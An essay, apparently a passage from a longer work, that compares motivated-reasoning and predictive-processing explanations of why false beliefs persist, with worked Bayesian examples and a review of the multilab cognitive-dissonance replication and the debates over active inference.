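Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that an action becomes more likely because it ended something unpleasant. It also helps explain why people with phobias keep avoiding what they fear. The relief makes him more likely to put the envelope away again, and his belief survives as a by-product because he never sees the figures that would correct it.

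Relief from tension can keep a belief in place only if the person has some suspicion that the belief is false. A man who had never wondered about his bank balance would feel no relief at leaving a bank statement unopened. Peirce remarked that an ostrich with its head in the sand has no reason to look up if it feels perfectly sure there is no danger. But such an ostrich also has no fear to relieve, so negative reinforcement can't be keeping its head down.

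The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, asks why this process doesn't stop people from recognising bad news at all. In reinforcement learning, a plan becomes more likely to be repeated if it turns out better than expected, and less likely if it turns out worse. Someone who goes to "Lion Country" and gets mauled should be less inclined to go again. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant. If the visual part of the brain learned in the same way, it would learn not to see lions, and the person would get eaten.

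Alexander infers that the brain must largely shield perception from this kind of learning, while leaving action open to it. Problems arise with actions that affect what a person knows. Someone who glimpses a yellowish blob has to turn their head to find out whether it is a lion. Most people would turn, but many of them dread opening their budgeting program when they think they are behind on their taxes.

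Alexander speculates that the brain may handle a novel problem such as taxes partly with systems that learn from pleasure and pain. If it relied on them entirely, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. If it relied on them for even a small part of the work, say 5 per cent, people might learn not to check. Political opinions offer many more chances to learn this kind of avoidance, because people have to decide which sources to read, how closely to read them, and how much weight to give each unwelcome fact.

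### Objections to the lion argument

Alexander answered several objections from readers in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One was that perception doesn't need to be protected from the influence of reward. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, but failing to see it is much worse, so a system that learned from total reward would still learn to see lions well.

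Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and if the investor dies before selling, no later reward or punishment depends on reading the arrow correctly. Yet the investor doesn't see red arrows as green. Alexander granted that the visual system might learn from reward more generally, so that it couldn't misread the arrow without impairing the rest of vision. He also pointed out that long-term rewards influence behaviour only inconsistently, since people on diets sometimes eat brownies, whereas people recognise lions every time.

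A commenter called Fox thought that the learning was working properly and that people simply hate letters from the tax office. Opening one may cause them more pain than they expect it to save. They may also underestimate how likely the letter is to contain bad news, or how much harm ignoring it will do. This is a serious rival explanation of the man's behaviour. If he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the envelope contains anything important, leaving it shut is a reasonable decision based on a poor estimate.

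Another commenter, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, objected that people remember and brood over terrible events. If unpleasantness taught the brain to drop a thought, people would forget these events first. The commenter proposed that people learn about whatever matters most to them, good or bad, and use what they learn to choose the best available action. Motivated reasoning would then come from how thoughts compete for attention. A thought would get attention if it was likely to be right or if its being right would have large consequences. On abstract subjects, where nobody gets clear feedback about what is likely, the size of the consequences would matter most.

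Several readers also mentioned timing. A mistake about a lion can have consequences within seconds, while a mistake on a tax return may have none for years. This suggests that wishes should distort beliefs most where errors have slow or distant consequences for the person who makes them, a prediction that doesn't depend on settling how the brain works. The man's overdraft is an intermediate case, because his bank charges him every month but the charges appear only on the statements he doesn't open.

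### Choosing the evidence without choosing the belief

Steven Byrnes (2023), in the post *Valence & Beliefs*, draws the boundary differently. "Valence" is his term for how appealing or unappealing a thought is when someone has it. People tend to continue and act on appealing thoughts and drop unappealing ones. He thinks the brain learns its picture of the world separately, by predicting what it will sense next and correcting the picture when a prediction is wrong. Someone who opens an empty wallet learns that it is empty, however much they hoped for cash.

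But people choose what they look at. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He couldn't make himself believe this by willpower, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about how he had picked them. Ordinary learning from those stories would then give him a sincere belief.

Few people would do this so deliberately. Byrnes thinks people learn from experience that engaging with a good argument against their view may leave them in doubt. If doubt is unappealing, because their friends would disapprove or because rebuilding an opinion is hard work, reading the argument becomes unappealing too, and they put it off.

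Something similar happens when people try to think of reasons. A person working out how to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind while trying out methods, and the appeal of the goal makes it easy to carry on. But an engineer who asks how a new design might fail has to keep the failure in mind, which is discouraging, and will be tempted to stop early. According to Byrnes, this is one reason organisations give the job of finding flaws to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail.

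The need account and the prediction account can both be right about such cases. The man's brain may be making a fair prediction from what he has let himself see, while fear determines what he sees. Alexander thinks that reward may also affect how far a person updates on a fact already in view. The two proposals would predict different reactions if the man's sister read a statement aloud to him. If wishes work only by steering him away from evidence, he should accept the figure. If they also affect how he weighs it, he might decide that the bank has made a mistake. Even then, Byrnes could say that the man was steering his thoughts by dwelling on the errors banks make and not on how rare they are.

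Byrnes raises the case that fits his account worst: a parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. The parent finds none of these thoughts appealing and doesn't want them to be true. Byrnes accepts that this is a counterexample to his rule and explains it by involuntary attention. Anxiety keeps the parent's attention on the subject, much as a bad itch would, so each time the parent drops one frightening thought, another on the same subject replaces it.

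That is plausible, but it means the theory allows two opposite responses to fear. The man might stop thinking about his overdraft, or he might lie awake worrying about it. Predicting which he will do would require some independent sign, such as how strong his anxiety is or how often something reminds him of the debt.

### Kunda's limit

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a reasonable observer. They try to be rational and believe they are being objective, but what they want affects which memories and rules of thumb come to mind as they build it. Williams's view that people can believe only what they can rationalise descends from this idea.

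Kunda and her colleagues found a limit to how far people change their views of themselves. When they led students to think that extraversion helps people succeed, the students described themselves as more extraverted. Introverted students did too, but they still saw themselves as less extraverted than the other students did. They apparently remembered some times when they had been outgoing, but not enough to support a completely different view of themselves.

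A wish can influence the case a person builds through several channels:

- **Search.** The man checks that his card still works, and leaves the drawer alone.
- **Memory.** He remembers the bonus he got in March better than the car repair in April.
- **Scrutiny.** When a shop declines his card he wonders whether the machine is faulty, a question he never asks when the payment goes through.
- **Trust in sources.** He believes a colleague who says that banks mostly send out advertising, and pays less attention to his sister, who worries about everything.

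None of these requires him to break the rules of probability. When the shop declined his card, his credence that he was solvent fell from 0.9 to 0.31, assuming that the chance of a decline is 2 per cent if he is solvent and 40 per cent if he is overdrawn. Suppose he recalls that this shop's machine has often malfunctioned, and raises the first figure to 20 per cent. A faulty machine would also decline more cards from overdrawn accounts, so the second figure rises to about 51 per cent. His credence then falls from 0.9 only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.051), or about 0.78.

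One passable excuse has been enough to keep him thinking he is probably solvent. But if a second shop declines his card the next day, and he has no reason to doubt its machine, his credence that he is solvent drops from 0.78 to about 0.15. To keep believing it, he would need another excuse, which would be harder to accept because several faulty machines in a row are less likely than one.

How strict the limit is may depend on the person's own standards. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, report that people differ in how impartially they think beliefs should follow the evidence, and that they sometimes approve of biased thinking. A mother who thinks she owes her son more faith than the evidence supports would have less need to feel objective. She would still find it hard to believe he was in the next room if she could see it was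 empty.

### One dollar, twenty dollars and a pill

Reinforcement and selective reasoning are two ways tension could affect belief. The best-known tests of whether it does come from research on cognitive dissonance. These experiments mostly create new attitudes, whereas the need account tries to explain why old beliefs persist. Still, if felt tension can change an attitude in the laboratory, it could plausibly keep one from changing elsewhere.

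In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a long and boring task, then asked some of them to tell the next participant that it was interesting. They paid some $1 for the lie and others $20. According to Buttlar and colleagues, the students who got $1 afterwards rated the task as more interesting, while those who got $20 did not change their view. This surprised psychologists who expected larger rewards to have larger effects. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good reason to lie, so the lie caused little conflict. Students who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, they argued, and could reduce the conflict by deciding that the task had been quite interesting after all.

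The psychologist Daryl Bem explained the same result in 1967 without appealing to tension. He argued that people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances. An onlooker who sees someone praise a task for $20 will assume they did it for the money. If the payment is only $1, the onlooker will guess that the speaker more or less means it, and the speaker may draw the same conclusion. Bem's explanation resembles the prediction account because, on both, the students draw a reasonable inference from misleading evidence.

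Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) tried to tell the two explanations apart by changing how people interpreted their tension. They gave students a placebo and told some that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no such effect. The students then wrote an essay against their own opinion. Among those who wrote it by choice, students who expected the pill to make them tense changed their attitudes less than those who expected no effect, while students who expected it to relax them changed theirs more.

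Dissonance theory explains this result. A student who blames the pill for feeling tense has no need to resolve the conflict, while one who feels tense despite taking a relaxing pill will conclude that the essay must be very troubling. Bem's theory gives no reason for the pill to matter, because an onlooker would draw the same conclusion from the essay whichever pill the writer had taken. The experiment is the most direct evidence here that felt tension drives attitude change, since Zanna and Cooper altered how people explained the feeling and kept the essay task the same. But it had only 70 participants, about ten in each of seven groups.

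### The replication

By then most researchers had stopped varying payment and varied choice instead. They told some participants to write an essay against their own views. They asked others to write the same essay but reminded them that they could refuse. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based the design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had 30 participants and found an effect size (d) of 2.40, meaning the gap between group averages was 2.4 times the typical spread of scores within a group. A typical effect in social psychology is about 0.4.

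In nearly all the laboratories, the experimenters told students that the university was considering a large rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments in favour. One group wrote these arguments after a reminder that taking part was voluntary, and another was told to write them. Students in a comparison group, who also heard that they could refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Most students had given their opinion of the fee rise at least a week earlier, and all of them gave it after writing. The table shows the average answers, on nine-point scales in the first four rows and five-point scales in the last two.

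| | Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | Argued for higher fees, on instruction | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise, before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the rise, after | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, among students asked twice | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
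| Felt conflicted while writing | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it made almost no difference to how much their attitudes changed (d = 0.017, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.071 to 0.11), so any real effect of choice is probably very small. A meta-analysis of similar earlier experiments had found an average effect of 0.81. The results did not differ significantly between laboratories, and they stayed much the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had not followed the essay instructions.

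Students who argued for higher fees moved about half a point further toward supporting them than students who wrote about something neutral (d = 0.31). The effect was modest, and the students who argued for the rise were still firmly against it.

This result is a problem for Bem's theory as well as for the version of dissonance theory that relies on choice. Bem's theory also predicts that choice should matter, because an onlooker learns little about people's opinions from an essay they had to write. The result fits better with Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is enough to cause dissonance. It also fits better with self-persuasion, in which people who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for a fee rise find some of them fairly convincing. Those arguments would be equally convincing whether or not people were told the task was voluntary.

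### Whether the discomfort did the work

Students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, and Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against Bem's explanation and in favour of dissonance theory. But writing an essay can make people uncomfortable and also persuade them, without the discomfort causing the persuasion.

Among students who argued for higher fees and felt free to refuse, those who reported more discomfort or conflict supported the rise less afterwards. One might expect the opposite if discomfort drove the change. The gap between this group as a whole and the neutral group was 0.46 points, and it grew to 0.51 when the researchers statistically adjusted for discomfort and to 0.63 when they adjusted for conflict. If these feelings had been responsible for the gap, it should have shrunk.

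This doesn't refute dissonance theory, because the students reported their feelings only after giving their opinions. Those who had changed their minds might have felt better and remembered the essay as less unpleasant. Students who hated the idea of higher fees may also have found the essay especially uncomfortable and been hard to persuade. The analyses were also exploratory, and the researchers had not designed the study to trace the role of emotion.

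A cleaner test of self-persuasion would have another group of students list the best arguments for a fee rise so that they could rebut them later. They would think of much the same arguments without arguing against their own side. If their attitudes shifted as much as the essay writers' did, tension would explain little of the essay writers' shift.

### Replies to the replication

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that students in the low-choice group, who wrote on instruction, still felt fairly free, since their average rating was close to the middle of the scale. Both groups may therefore have felt enough dissonance to change their attitudes. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that they had found nine earlier studies in which low-choice participants felt even freer, yet the original researchers had interpreted the results as support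 for the theory.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that students blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, much as Zanna and Cooper's students blamed the pill. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this should also have removed the difference between the fee essays and the neutral ones. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones thought the short task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that, if so, dissonance would hardly ever occur in ordinary life, because people are nearly always in the middle of doing something.

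In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data according to how free each student reported feeling, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Students who argued for higher fees shifted their attitudes towards their essay only if they reported feeling very free. Dissonance theory predicts this, but the experimenters hadn't randomly assigned students to feel free. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that people with strong opinions may both feel less free when arguing against them and be harder to persuade. They add that the relationship between reported freedom and attitudes was reversed in the neutral group, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

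The older literature can't easily settle the dispute because its experiments were small. Sleegers and colleagues gathered 104 studies in which participants wrote essays and researchers varied how much choice they had. In the studies other than their own, groups averaged fewer than 17 people, and no study averaged more than 70 per group. A study needs about 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology. None of the earlier studies had registered its plan in advance. Published effects in such a field are likely to be exaggerated, and some may be false positives.

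There is good evidence that arguing against one's own view is uncomfortable and shifts attitudes slightly. The evidence that the discomfort causes the shift comes mainly from small experiments like the one with the pill. Researchers could repeat that experiment with several hundred people in each group, leaving out the reminder about choice, which made no difference. If students who blamed the pill for their discomfort still moved half a point towards higher fees, it would be hard to argue that they had changed their minds to feel better.

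Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about the man with the drawer. The students had to think about tuition fees at a screen for at least three minutes, whereas he can relieve his tension by turning on the football.

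## How a predicting brain comes to hold false beliefs

The prediction account explains why people stay wrong without appealing to tension. Its most developed form is predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts signals from the senses and corrects itself when a prediction fails. This process corrects most false beliefs, but it can also preserve some of them.

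### Prediction, error and precision

The signals that reach a person's eyes and ears are not enough to identify what caused them. *The Problems with Prediction* gives the example of a clang from behind a door marked "KITCHEN". Someone who knows about kitchens hears pots and pans, although many other things could make the same noise.

Predictive processing explains false beliefs by proposing that the brain models the world in layers. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, by Yon, Heyes and Press, describes higher brain areas as holding hypotheses about the activity to expect in lower ones. The lower areas send back the prediction error, the difference between what the brain expected to sense and what it sensed. If the error is large, the higher areas revise their hypotheses until the predictions fit better.

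Some errors are worth learning from and others are noise. Tourism figures from Rio de Janeiro during the Olympics, for example, would be a poor guide to ordinary years. The brain therefore has to estimate the precision, or reliability, of each signal. Its expectations have a precision too. In statistics, precision is one divided by the variance, so a source whose readings scatter widely has low precision.

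*Perceptual multistability* (2025) gives the rule for revision: the new estimate is the old one plus a share of the prediction error, and the share depends on the two precisions. The same rule can take the form of a weighted average:

new estimate = (prior precision × prior estimate + evidence precision × evidence) / (prior precision + evidence precision)

Ruth thinks her colleague Derek is hostile to her. On a scale from 0 for warm to 10 for hostile, she puts him at 8, with a precision of 9. One morning he holds the lift for her and asks about her weekend, which she would rate at 2. The encounter lasts only a few seconds, so she gives it a precision of 1:

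(9 × 8 + 1 × 2) / (9 + 1) = 7.4

Suppose instead that a delayed train strands them together for two hours and he is just as friendly. If she gives this evidence a precision of 9, her estimate moves much further:

(9 × 8 + 9 × 2) / (9 + 9) = 5

The prediction error is 6 points both times, but she corrects for a tenth of it after the lift and half of it after the train.

The precisions also add up, so Ruth's estimate has a precision of 10 after the lift. Her opinion is now slightly milder, but she holds it slightly more firmly, even though Derek has just behaved quite differently from what she expected. This follows from treating the precisions as known. In a more elaborate model, a big surprise could make her doubt her own judgement.

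Like Bayes' rule, of which it is a special case, the formula has no term for what Ruth wants.

### Four ways to stay wrong without a motive

Suppose Derek likes Ruth. She could keep believing he is hostile for at least four reasons unrelated to wanting to believe it.

She may have started out very sure. With a prior precision of 99, the friendly moment in the lift would take her only from 8 to 7.94. The hollow-face illusion is an extreme case from perception, in which the inside of a mask looks like a face bulging outwards, even though viewers have no reason to want it to. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026) attributes the illusion to an expectation about faces so precise that it overwhelms the signals about depth. If so, the illusion should weaken when those signals improve, for example when the viewer stands close and uses both eyes.

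However, people who know that the mask is hollow can still see it as bulging. They have a false perception but no false belief, so the illusion doesn't show that beliefs work the same way. Kaltenboeck (2016), in *When people hold weird beliefs and can't give them up*, notes that the theory did not yet fully specify where consciously held beliefs belong in the brain's model. He assumes they sit near the top.

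If the evidence keeps coming, a strong prior only delays correction. With a prior precision of 9, Ruth's estimate would reach 5 after nine encounters like the one in the lift, and 3 after 45. If she sees Derek every day, her belief should not last the year. It does, so the theory needs more than a strong prior to explain why.

Ruth may judge the evidence unreliable. Kaltenboeck imagines someone who thinks there is a spider in the bathroom and can't go and look. A trusted friend's report that there is no spider might change the person's mind, while the same report from a neighbour who enjoys lying might not. Distrusting the neighbour is sensible, but it will preserve a false belief whenever the neighbour happens to be telling the truth. Ruth may similarly distrust Derek's charm because she has heard that he is charming to everyone's face.

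*Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings* (2025) applies the idea to people in the United States who reported seeing drones and stayed convinced after experts gave other explanations. An expert's correction is second-hand and seldom arrives while the witness is looking at the lights, so the witness may not give it enough weight to interpret the lights differently. Corrections from trusted officials should get more weight, though perhaps still not enough. This explanation doesn't require witnesses to have enjoyed seeing something strange, though some may have.

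The opposite mistake can be just as damaging. Chris Frith and Karl Friston, whose work Kaltenboeck draws on, compare a delusion to an oversensitive warning light in a car. The garage finds nothing wrong, but the light stays on. To a driver who trusts the light, it makes sense to conclude that the garage is incompetent and, when an inspector clears the garage, that the inspector is corrupt.

Ruth may also accept the evidence but add an assumption that explains it away. Suppose her credence that Derek is hostile is 0.8, and he brings her a coffee. She thinks a hostile colleague would do this 10 per cent of the time and a friendly one 80 per cent, so her credence should fall to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16), or about 0.33.

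Then it occurs to her that he might want a favour, and she puts the chance of that at one half. A hostile colleague who wanted a favour would be as likely to bring coffee as a friendly one. The overall chance of coffee from a hostile colleague is now 45 per cent, so her credence that he is hostile falls only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69.

The coffee should also raise her credence that he wants something, from 0.5 to about 0.77. If weeks pass and he asks for nothing, she ought to drop that assumption, and the coffee should then count in his favour. The assumption can protect her belief for longer only if she never checks it or keeps finding new ones.

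Clinical psychologists call this kind of reinterpretation "immunization", and the term also covers doubting the source of the evidence. *On the Maintenance of Expectations in Major Depression* gives the example of a person who expects to fail, succeeds, and decides that the task must have been easy. The review *Unraveling Negative Expectations and Nocebo-Related Effects in Musculoskeletal Pain* reports that experimenters have made negative expectations more persistent with instructions that encourage immunization, and less persistent with instructions that discourage it.

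Those instructions matter because other experiments in the field give weaker evidence. *Exploring the path of persisting dysfunctional expectations* points out that researchers typically create a negative expectation, contradict it, and count any failure to revise it as immunization. Participants might have kept the expectation for another reason, such as the design of the task.

Finally, Ruth may act in ways that never test her belief. If she takes the stairs when Derek is waiting for the lift, she will have no friendly encounters to learn from. She may even produce evidence for her belief by greeting him so coldly that he becomes cold in return. *A Revised Framework for the Investigation of Expectation Update Versus Maintenance* uses the term "assimilation" for behaviour that makes an expectation more likely to come true.

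Ruth takes the stairs because she believes Derek is hostile and would rather not meet him. Psychologists find the same pattern when anxious people avoid what they fear. Her belief gives her a reason to avoid Derek, but it need not comfort her.

Several of these processes may support the same belief. Kaltenboeck proposes that supernatural beliefs can "hijack" a healthy mind because they fit a wide range of experiences and influence what the believer later perceives, does and learns. Someone who believes in ghosts might hear a creaking floor as footsteps and dismiss a carpenter's explanation. Kaltenboeck calls this account speculative.

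### When precision explains too much

Explanations that appeal to precision risk merely redescribing the result. We can always say afterwards that the evidence was more or less precise than Ruth's prior, depending on whether she changed her mind. A defender of the need account makes the same mistake by naming a new need after every result.

*Authority-Level Priors* (2026) raises the related objection that saying a belief has a high-precision prior describes its persistence but doesn't explain why that prior stays dominant as evidence for alternatives builds up. A high-precision prior also doesn't explain why people sometimes change suddenly and permanently, without the slow accumulation of evidence that Bayesian updating usually requires.

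The theory can meet the first objection in Ruth's case if it specifies in advance what sets the precisions. If her distrust of Derek comes from experience with two-faced colleagues, someone with the same experience should distrust him equally, and someone without it should come to trust him sooner. Physical measurements might also help. *Perception Is All You Need* cites pupil dilation as a sign of the brain adjusting precision, although it couldn't show what Ruth thinks of Derek.

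### Desires as predictions

So far the theory has been about how people find out what is true, but its most ambitious supporters also want it to explain people's desires.

A mismatch between a prediction and the world can end in two ways: the brain can revise the prediction, or the body can act to make it true. Theorists call the whole scheme active inference, though Yon and colleagues use the term for the second way only. Reaching for a glass of water would go like this:

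1. The brain predicts the sensations of a hand round a glass.
2. The hand is still on the table, so there is a prediction error.
3. The brain gives the prediction high precision, and gives little weight to the signals that show where the hand really is.
4. Reflexes move the arm until the sensations match the prediction.

On this view, a preference is an expectation that resists revision until action makes it true. A hungry rat expects not to be hungry, so it expects to press a lever for food, and that expectation leads it to press the lever.

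The predictions that control movement give no reason to think that Ruth's opinion of Derek does anything for her. The prediction of a hand round a glass is false when the brain makes it, persists despite the evidence, and helps the person get a drink. If such predictions counted as beliefs, every unsatisfied desire would involve a useful false belief. But a person reaching for a glass doesn't think they are already holding it.

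Yon and colleagues doubt that one state can be both a belief and a desire, even in movement. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a prediction that acts as a desire can't also track the facts. Yet people do track their hands as they reach, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it. Addiction is also hard to explain this way, because people can crave a drug they expect not to enjoy.

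### The dark room

If the brain's only aim is to minimise prediction error, a dark, silent room should be ideal. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why people don't find such a room and stay there. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who replies that hunger doesn't explain it, because "I will get more and more hungry, and then die" is an easy prediction to make.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent has to minimise error over the long run. Leaving the room brings surprises now but teaches the agent things that help it predict better later. This explains curiosity well, but not why someone rereads a favourite poem or why a terminally ill patient takes a last trip.

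The more common reply is that a dark room is surprising to humans. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that surprise depends on an agent's model of the world, and people's models include innate expectations such as not being dehydrated. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name, Lundh (2026) uses this reply against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who has recently revived the objection. Humans expect light, unlike some animals that have evolved to live in caves.

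Sun and Firestone accept that this can explain why people leave dark rooms, but think the explanation is too flexible. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, then they also dance because they predict dancing, and give to charity because they predict good deeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had a similar difficulty when he tried to explain all behaviour by reward. When asked why people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, he answered that they reward themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that an explanation like this would fit any behaviour.

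Van de Cruys, Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that the predictions are not arbitrary. They argue that people's optimism about their own futures has identifiable sources. The body supplies some expectations, such as having adequate blood sugar even in a famine. Others come from habit, or from parents and peers. On their account, a hunger striker refuses food because an ideological expectation has temporarily gained more precision than the bodily one.

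Clark and his co-authors see no fixed line between beliefs and desires. A child may see herself as brilliant at maths and study hard to make it true. If she keeps getting poor marks, she may lower her opinion of herself, and what worked as a goal then works as a belief. In their account, precision determines whether she tries to make her view of herself true or revises it.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answered that this reintroduces desire. An optimistic prediction is a prediction that what one wants will happen, so nobody can say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the person wants. Expecting a day of solitary meditation is optimistic for an ascetic but pessimistic for someone who loves parties. Bodily needs don't settle which predictions are optimistic either, because few people would stay in a dark room even if a drip and a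 thermostat kept their bodies in perfect balance.

Clark could reply that the ascetic has learned different expectations from the party-goer. But Sun and Firestone point out that people make predictions they hope will turn out false. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If strong predictions cause the behaviour they predict, this expectation should make the person drink more.

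Van de Cruys and colleagues can answer part of this objection because they give predictions about bodily sensations a special role in action, so a person can expect a stock-market crash without trying to cause one. This answer works less well for the person who expects to drink but wants not to, because drinking is a bodily action. A theory needs some way to represent both the expectation and the desire. Ruth similarly expects Derek to be hostile but wishes he weren't.

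### One kind of state or two

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that predictive processing is really two theories. "Humean" refers to the view, named after David Hume, that explaining an action requires both a belief and a desire.

Clark and his co-authors defend what Junker and colleagues call the optimistic version, which has only predictions with different precisions. It is simple, but it struggles with cases such as one from Klein. To make a thirsty person act, the prediction "when I'm thirsty, I drink water" must resist revision. But if the water turns out to be contaminated, the person should revise that prediction. An exception for contaminated water would handle that case, but the brain would need a vast number of such exceptions, many for situations nobody has met before.

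The other version scores each possible plan by its "expected free energy", which Junker and colleagues break down like this:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Plans that would teach the agent something have lower ambiguity, and plans that lead towards outcomes it prefers have lower risk. The agent tends to choose the plan with the lowest sum of ambiguity and risk. Researchers who build these models keep the agent's preferred outcomes and its beliefs about its surroundings in separate tables.

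Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers seeing red to blue. It explores and finds only blue, so it learns that its world is blue, but it still prefers red. *Active Inference* (2026) likewise finds that such models keep beliefs separate from preferences, as Humean theories require.

Some modellers have tried to restore the simpler picture by having agents learn preferences as they learn beliefs, from how often things happen. Junker and colleagues compare the result to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he must like it, and eats it for the rest of his life. Real diners can dislike a dish after one bite, so frequency alone can't explain their preferences.

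Predictive processing is elegant if it has only predictions, but then it can't explain much of what people do. Adding preferences that change by different rules from beliefs lets it explain more, though it is then no longer a theory on which everything in the mind is prediction. Adding them seems better, because predictions alone give no good account of people who expect what they dread. Lundh, who is otherwise sympathetic to the theory, also doubts that values reduce to beliefs, and finds it hard to accept that bacteria have beliefs about how likely things are.

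### Broad and narrow prediction theories

Whether predictive processing competes with the need account depends on how much it is meant to explain. *The Problems with Prediction* describes a range of positions, from theories of a few perceptual processes to Friston's free energy principle, which covers all adaptive behaviour in living things. The important difference for why false beliefs persist is whether what people want can affect how they revise their beliefs.

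A broad prediction theory allows this. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, extend active inference by giving agents preferences about their own beliefs. Their agents settle on the belief with the highest score:

score = how good the belief feels + α × how well it explains the evidence − λ × how far it departs from the prior

The number α is the weight the agent gives to explaining the evidence, and λ is the weight it gives to keeping its existing beliefs. If both are 1 and every belief feels equally good, the agent follows Bayes' rule.

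Suppose the man with the unopened bank statements works like this, with both numbers set to 1, and that being certain he is solvent would feel one unit better to him than being certain he is overdrawn. The formula then multiplies his odds of being solvent by about 2.7. After the shop declines his card, his credence that he is solvent falls from 0.9 to 0.55. The evidence alone would have lowered it to 0.31, so it is because of his wish that he still thinks he is probably solvent.

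This expresses the need account in the mathematics of prediction. Kruglanski, Jasko and Friston had already combined the two in a theory that all thinking is partly wishful. Hyland and Albarracin tested their model only in simulations. Two agents with the same prior and evidence but opposite preferences ended up with different beliefs, unless the model gave the evidence a good deal of weight or penalised changes in belief. The simulations show that the model can produce polarisation, but not that people become polarised for this reason.

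Evidence that comfort sustains beliefs does not count against a broad theory if the theory allows comfort to be one of the things a belief is for. Nor does it count against the optimistic version, in which any wish can be redescribed as a precise expectation. Neither gives a defender of the prediction account a reason to deny that relief keeps the man's belief in place.

On a narrow prediction theory, beliefs are shaped only by accuracy, so people's desires do not affect how much weight they give to evidence. For example, the agent that prefers red still learns that its world is blue. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar distinction mathematically. In its account, an agent that minimises free energy without preferences comes to represent its surroundings accurately, and adding preferences makes it also fit them in ways that suit it.

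Predictive processing is also easier to defend when its claims are narrower. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, argues that sending only errors up through the brain can be slow. Someone who opens the front door and finds an elephant needs to know what is there, and learning only that it is "not what you expected" helps little. But he thinks local prediction models do explain some things, such as parts of vision and the control of movement.

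Facchin and Viola, in *Structure and function in the predictive brain*, object that if every brain area only minimises prediction error, it is hard to explain why damage to one particular area leaves people unable to recognise faces. They recommend combining the theory with more traditional accounts of what each area does. A narrow theory can accept both points, but neither shows that beliefs are shaped only by accuracy.

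In a narrow theory such as Byrnes's, desires can still influence what people look at. If the man strongly prefers not to see a negative balance, leaving the envelope shut may score better than opening it, even though he would learn more by opening it.

The two accounts conflict over how he weighs the evidence once he has it. According to the need account, at least in the form Hyland and Albarracin model, he may give the declined card less weight because he dreads being in debt. On a narrow prediction theory, he can give it less weight only because he has reason to think card machines are unreliable. A man with the same experience of card machines who didn't mind debt would reach the same credence.

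## Models that give a belief both accuracy and value

Hyland and Albarracin added comfort to a theory of prediction. Economists had already built similar models, but they started with people who make sensible decisions and asked what changes if those people's beliefs can also please or frighten them.

In standard economic models, people get satisfaction only from what happens to them, and they use probabilities to choose between actions. Free information can never leave them worse off, because they can always ignore it. In models with belief-based utility, people also get satisfaction from their beliefs, so bad news can hurt them even when nobody can act on it. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) takes this idea from the economist W. S. Jevons, who held that people care about the future only because anticipating it affects how they feel now.

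If people feel better when they expect good things, the theory has to explain why they don't always expect the best. In 1982, George Akerlof and William Dickens gave the example of a worker in a dangerous industry. He feels less afraid if he plays down the risk of an accident, but then he may not use safety equipment.

### Comfort now, mistakes later

Brunnermeier and Parker turned this trade-off into a general theory in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). They assume that people hold whatever beliefs make them happiest on average over their lives. Optimism is pleasant because people enjoy looking forward to things, but people also act on their beliefs, so someone who wrongly expects to be rich next year will save too little this year.

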